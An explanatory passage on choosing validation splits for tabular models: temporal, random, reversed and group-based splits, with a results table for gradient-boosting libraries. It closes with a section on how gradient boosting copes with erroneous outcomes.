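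Holding out the newest records for validation prevents the model from training on the records that are usually most similar to future ones. *Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift* measures how much this harms models on TabReD's datasets. Cai and Ye tried validating on random records, and also tried a reversed split, which trains on the newest records and validates on older ones. They chose the older records so that the gap in time resembled the gap between training and use. The table compares both methods with holding out the newest records. All the models used the same later test data.

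| Model | Accuracy, random | Accuracy, reversed | Spread of results, random | Spread of results, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | +1.8% | +2.1% | +456% | −15% |
| CatBoost | +2.1% | +2.4% | +105% | −31% |
| LightGBM | +1.7% | +2.1% | +616% | +9% |

"Accuracy" here is the average relative improvement in the benchmark's scores, and the spread is their standard deviation. Random validation produced models that were better on average but much less consistent, while the reversed split gave the same benefit without most of the instability. The reversed split assumes that the data change about as much between periods whether one goes forward or backward in time, so it would not prepare a lender for a sudden closure.

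These results concern how to choose a model, but an analyst still needs a test on later records to estimate how well the chosen model will work next year. *Beyond IID* uses a compromise to make the choice. It divides the training period into intervals, fits a model for each interval on the data outside it, and averages the models' predictions, so the newest records help train all but one of the models.

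Group-based validation shows whether a model has learned to recognise its sources. The musk dataset in *Beyond IID* has several rows for each molecule. When the researchers split the rows at random, almost every model had zero error because rows from the same molecule appeared on both sides. Keeping each molecule's rows together made the task hard again. In a smaller test on grouped and temporal data, choosing LightGBM's settings with matching validation splits improved its results on new data.

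The right validation split depends on how the model will be used. In an example from *Beyond IID*, an investigator looking for fraud among past transactions can validate on a random sample of them, but a bank that wants to block new fraud needs to validate on later transactions.

Holding out groups can sometimes expose contamination too. Suppose one of the lender's branches records 30% of its defaults as repaid. A model fitted to the other branches predicts that 8% of this branch's loans will default, but the branch's records show 5.6%. The gap could also mean that the branch has safer customers, so someone has to check a sample of its loans. Random validation would mix the branch's records into both the training and validation sets and show no gap.

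### A more exact claim

With squared loss and the default settings, gradient boosting does not limit how far one wrong outcome can move its predictions, and its output does not indicate whether any training records resembled the record being predicted. It would be too broad to say that boosting has no built-in defence.

Trees still have partial defences. They are insensitive to the size of extreme inputs, can confine the effect of an isolated error, and hold the prediction constant when an input leaves the training range. Most of the usual settings delay or reduce the effect of a bad outcome. A different loss can bound that effect, as can a cap on leaf values if the analyst also sets a sensible starting value. No setting enables the model to detect that the relation between inputs and outcome has changed since training.
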